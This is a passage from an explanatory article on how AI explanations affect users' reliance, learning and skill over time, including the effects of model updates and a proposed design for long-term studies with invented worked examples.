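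Each of the three kinds of help was tested in a separate experiment, so the comparison between them is indirect. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid workers, but the replication used only volunteers, so this difference is unlikely to explain the result. The screen design could more plausibly explain it. Green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended meal in the other designs, so people may have noticed the explanation more when it appeared alone.

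Nobody received a recommendation without an explanation, so the experiments also can't show whether adding an explanation to advice helps people learn. Paid participants typically finished the study in six minutes, so we don't know whether they would have remembered the facts a month later. People with high need for cognition learned more than others did from explanations given without recommendations (0.388 against 0.255, p = 0.02), so this design might widen differences between users.

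An AI can also give a wrong explanation for a right answer. Accepting the answer does no immediate harm, but people may learn a false rule from the explanation. *Don’t be Fooled* (2024) argues that researchers need to study how such explanations affect people after the AI is no longer available. A test of unaided skill could include cases in which the false rule leads to a wrong answer. For example, if the AI has told people that avocados are rich in protein, the test should include a question on protein in which the avocado dish is the wrong choice.

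### When the AI changes

An update can make an AI's users less accurate even when it makes the AI more accurate. Wang and Yin describe an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people performed significantly worse after an update caused the AI to make new kinds of mistakes on cases it used to get right.

An invented example illustrates how large the loss can be. An AI identifies animals in 100 photographs, 20 of them taken at night. It gets all the night photographs wrong and all the others right. Its users have learned this, so they judge the night photographs themselves and get 14 right, for a total of 94. An update then makes the AI right on all the night photographs but wrong on ten of the others. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but users who still rely on their own judgment for the night photographs and on the AI for the rest get 14 + 70 = 84 right. An explanation that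 had taught them to distrust the AI at night would now reduce their accuracy.

An update to an AI system can change the measured benefit of its explanations even if users' habits stay the same. In the earlier invented example where explanations reduced underreliance but increased overreliance, they raised accuracy by 2 percentage points with an AI that was right 80% of the time. If an update made the AI right 95% of the time, the gain would be 4.25 points, so the explanations would seem about twice as useful even though people were no better at using them.

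Wang and Yin studied updates that change the explanations themselves. In one experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, and in two others, 394 and 412 people predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. The AI explained each answer by showing the two features that had contributed most to it. After 15 cases, participants heard that the AI was being updated, waited ten seconds, and then judged 15 more. Everyone saw the same AI answers for these later cases, but the explanations used the same features as before for some participants, partly different features for others, and mostly different features for the rest.

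The new explanations had no reliable effect on how often people agreed with the AI, but for loans they did affect people's satisfaction with it. Satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations (95% interval 0.12 to 0.63) when explanations switched from citing features that seem irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, to citing mostly sensible ones, such as credit score. It fell by 0.39 (0.17 to 0.60) after the reverse switch. Trust moved in the same directions, by 0.27 and 0.20, but both intervals just included zero. For mushrooms, about which most people know little, neither trust nor satisfaction changed reliably.

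Fewer than a third of the participants in each experiment could correctly answer three questions about how the original AI worked, so most probably hadn't formed a mental model that an update could disrupt. Among those who answered correctly, trust and satisfaction changed more after the loan updates, but agreement with the AI still didn't change reliably. But agreement is an insensitive measure because it includes cases in which people had already reached the AI's answer themselves. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would have been more sensitive, and the researchers could have calculated both because everyone answered before seeing the advice.

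People who noticed a larger change in the explanations also tended to believe the AI had become more accurate. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect any update to be an improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update made it perform worse. So a trust rating is a poor way to find out whether users have noticed a bad update.

Explanations that show what an AI has learned can help people follow how it changes. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), participants watched an AI learn to classify simple images. Without explanations, 35% believed that it had learned the correct rule. The figure was 65% with explanations that gradually settled on the right pixels, and 12% with explanations that never did. These percentages are consistent with only 17 participants, and the rule was simple enough for them to recognise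 from two highlighted pixels. If they couldn't have recognised the rule, they might not have been able to tell learning from random change.

The cases can change while the AI stays the same, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating younger patients. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied more on an AI for cases unlike those it had learned from, because they expected to do worse on those cases themselves. This is risky because the AI's past accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar cases. Researchers should test explanations on unfamiliar cases separately, since a few hard new cases will barely change an overall average.

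### Studies over weeks and months

There are very few long-term studies. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) reviewed 52 publications on AI that supports clinical decisions and listed as a recurring weakness the lack of studies that follow clinicians over time. Two recent studies measured people repeatedly, but neither tested what explanations add to advice.

In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), 28 physicians kept diaries about a clinical AI assistant. They rated how much time it saved and how well it supported their decisions, and neither rating changed significantly over the five study days (p = 0.657 and p = 0.463). Only ten physicians filled in the diary on all five days, so the test could have detected only a large change. Five days is also too short for novelty to wear off.

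The MIT Media Lab describes a study with three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot. Talking to the chatbot improved their judgements of the discussed items. This design is a good model for long-term tests of explanations because the unaided round can reveal when people do better with help but get worse, or no better, without it.

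Karraz and Shahin propose a framework for evaluating clinical AI after hospitals have started using it. It traces how the system affects the clinician's response, and how that response affects the quality of decisions and patient safety. It also includes three feedback loops. In the short term, good and bad outcomes change how much clinicians trust the AI. In the medium term, hospitals use the results to adjust the system. In the long term, clinicians who stop reasoning for themselves lose skill, which makes them rely on the AI more.

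They illustrate it with an AI that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over 12 months, an emergency department would record how often staff accepted incorrect alerts and how often they rechecked a patient's vital signs when the AI gave no alert. The cases without alerts matter because staff may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe, which is called "AI Omission Trust" in the framework. An explanation that appears only with an alert could not prevent this.

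The framework is a proposal based on a reading of the literature, and the paper says that the framework's links and loops still need testing. The sepsis example treats a decline in rechecking as an early sign of lost skill, but staff might recheck less because they have correctly learned when the AI is reliable. Only a test without the AI could show whether they had become worse at recognising sepsis. The example also has no comparison group, so it couldn't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the alerts.

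### A plan for repeated measurement

A long-term test of an explanation needs to follow two groups over the same period, one that gets advice with the explanation and one that gets the advice alone. Practice, staff shortages and seasonal illnesses then affect both groups.

| When | What to measure | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, before anyone uses the AI | Accuracy and time without help | Whether the groups start with equal skill |
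| After training | Accuracy, reliance, time and effort, plus a simulation test | Whether people can use the explanation at all |
| After routine use, for example in weeks 8 and 26 | The same, plus accuracy without the AI | Whether the effect outlasts novelty, and whether skills have changed |
| After each update | Overreliance and underreliance, plus a simulation test | Whether users have noticed what changed |
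| After withdrawal of the explanation | Accuracy with advice alone, then without the AI | Whether people learned from the explanation or depended on it |

Some cases should be anchor cases, which stay the same throughout the study and have known answers. If people's accuracy rises on everyday cases but not on anchor cases, the everyday cases have probably become easier. People may remember anchor cases, so researchers should prepare several equally difficult sets, rotate them between sessions and never reveal the answers. A hospital could use old scans with confirmed diagnoses, so that no patient is at risk.

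Researchers should also save the AI's original answers and explanations for the anchor cases so that, after an update, they can randomly show some people the saved version and others the new one. If people shown the new version do worse than those shown the saved one, the update is responsible. If people shown the saved version do worse than people did with it before the update, the users have changed.

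When researchers withdraw the explanation, both groups have the same advice, so any difference between them comes from what people learned or got used to. If people who used to have explanations still do better than the others, they have probably learned something lasting. If they do worse, they had come to depend on the explanations. Mental effort may take longer to return to normal, since students in the code-reading experiment still reacted more slowly after the chatbot was removed.

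The result to follow is the difference between the groups at each point, and how it changes:

change in effect = (explained − alone, later) − (explained − alone, earlier)

If the standard error of the difference is s each time and the correlation between a person's earlier and later scores is r, the standard error of the change is

s × √(2(1 − r))

If the correlation r is 0.5, the standard error of the change equals s, so researchers can measure the change as precisely as a single difference. If they recruited new people each time, r would be zero and the standard error would be 41% larger.

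People who find an explanation tiresome may drop out of the study, which would make the explanation look better over time. Researchers should try to test everyone they originally assigned to a group, including people who have stopped opening the explanation, and report how many left each group.

In the following invented results, insurance staff check claims with an AI's advice:

| Average time per claim | Advice alone | Explained advice | Effect of the explanation |
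|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 60 seconds | 80 seconds | +20 seconds |
| Week 8 | 50 seconds | 45 seconds | −5 seconds |

Researchers who stopped after week 1 would conclude that the explanation slows people down, which is wrong for anyone who will use it for years. Researchers who instead followed only the group with explanations would overestimate the benefit, crediting the explanation with saving 35 seconds. People with advice alone also became ten seconds faster, and the explanation saves only five seconds compared with advice alone.

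The time people lose early on still counts. If the effect changes by the same amount each week and each person checks 100 claims a week, each person loses a total of 100 minutes over the first eight weeks. If they then save five seconds per claim, they need another 12 weeks to make up the lost time. The explanation would save time overall for permanent staff but not for someone hired for three months.

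The times also don't show why the explanation saves five seconds in week 8. If staff had just stopped reading it, they should take about as long as people with advice alone. They may have become quick at using it to check claims, or it may have reassured them so often that they no longer check. Suppose 30% of people with advice alone accept the AI's mistakes in both weeks. If the figure for people with explanations stays at 20%, they are catching mistakes as well as before in less time. If it rises to 45%, they are saving time by letting more mistakes through.
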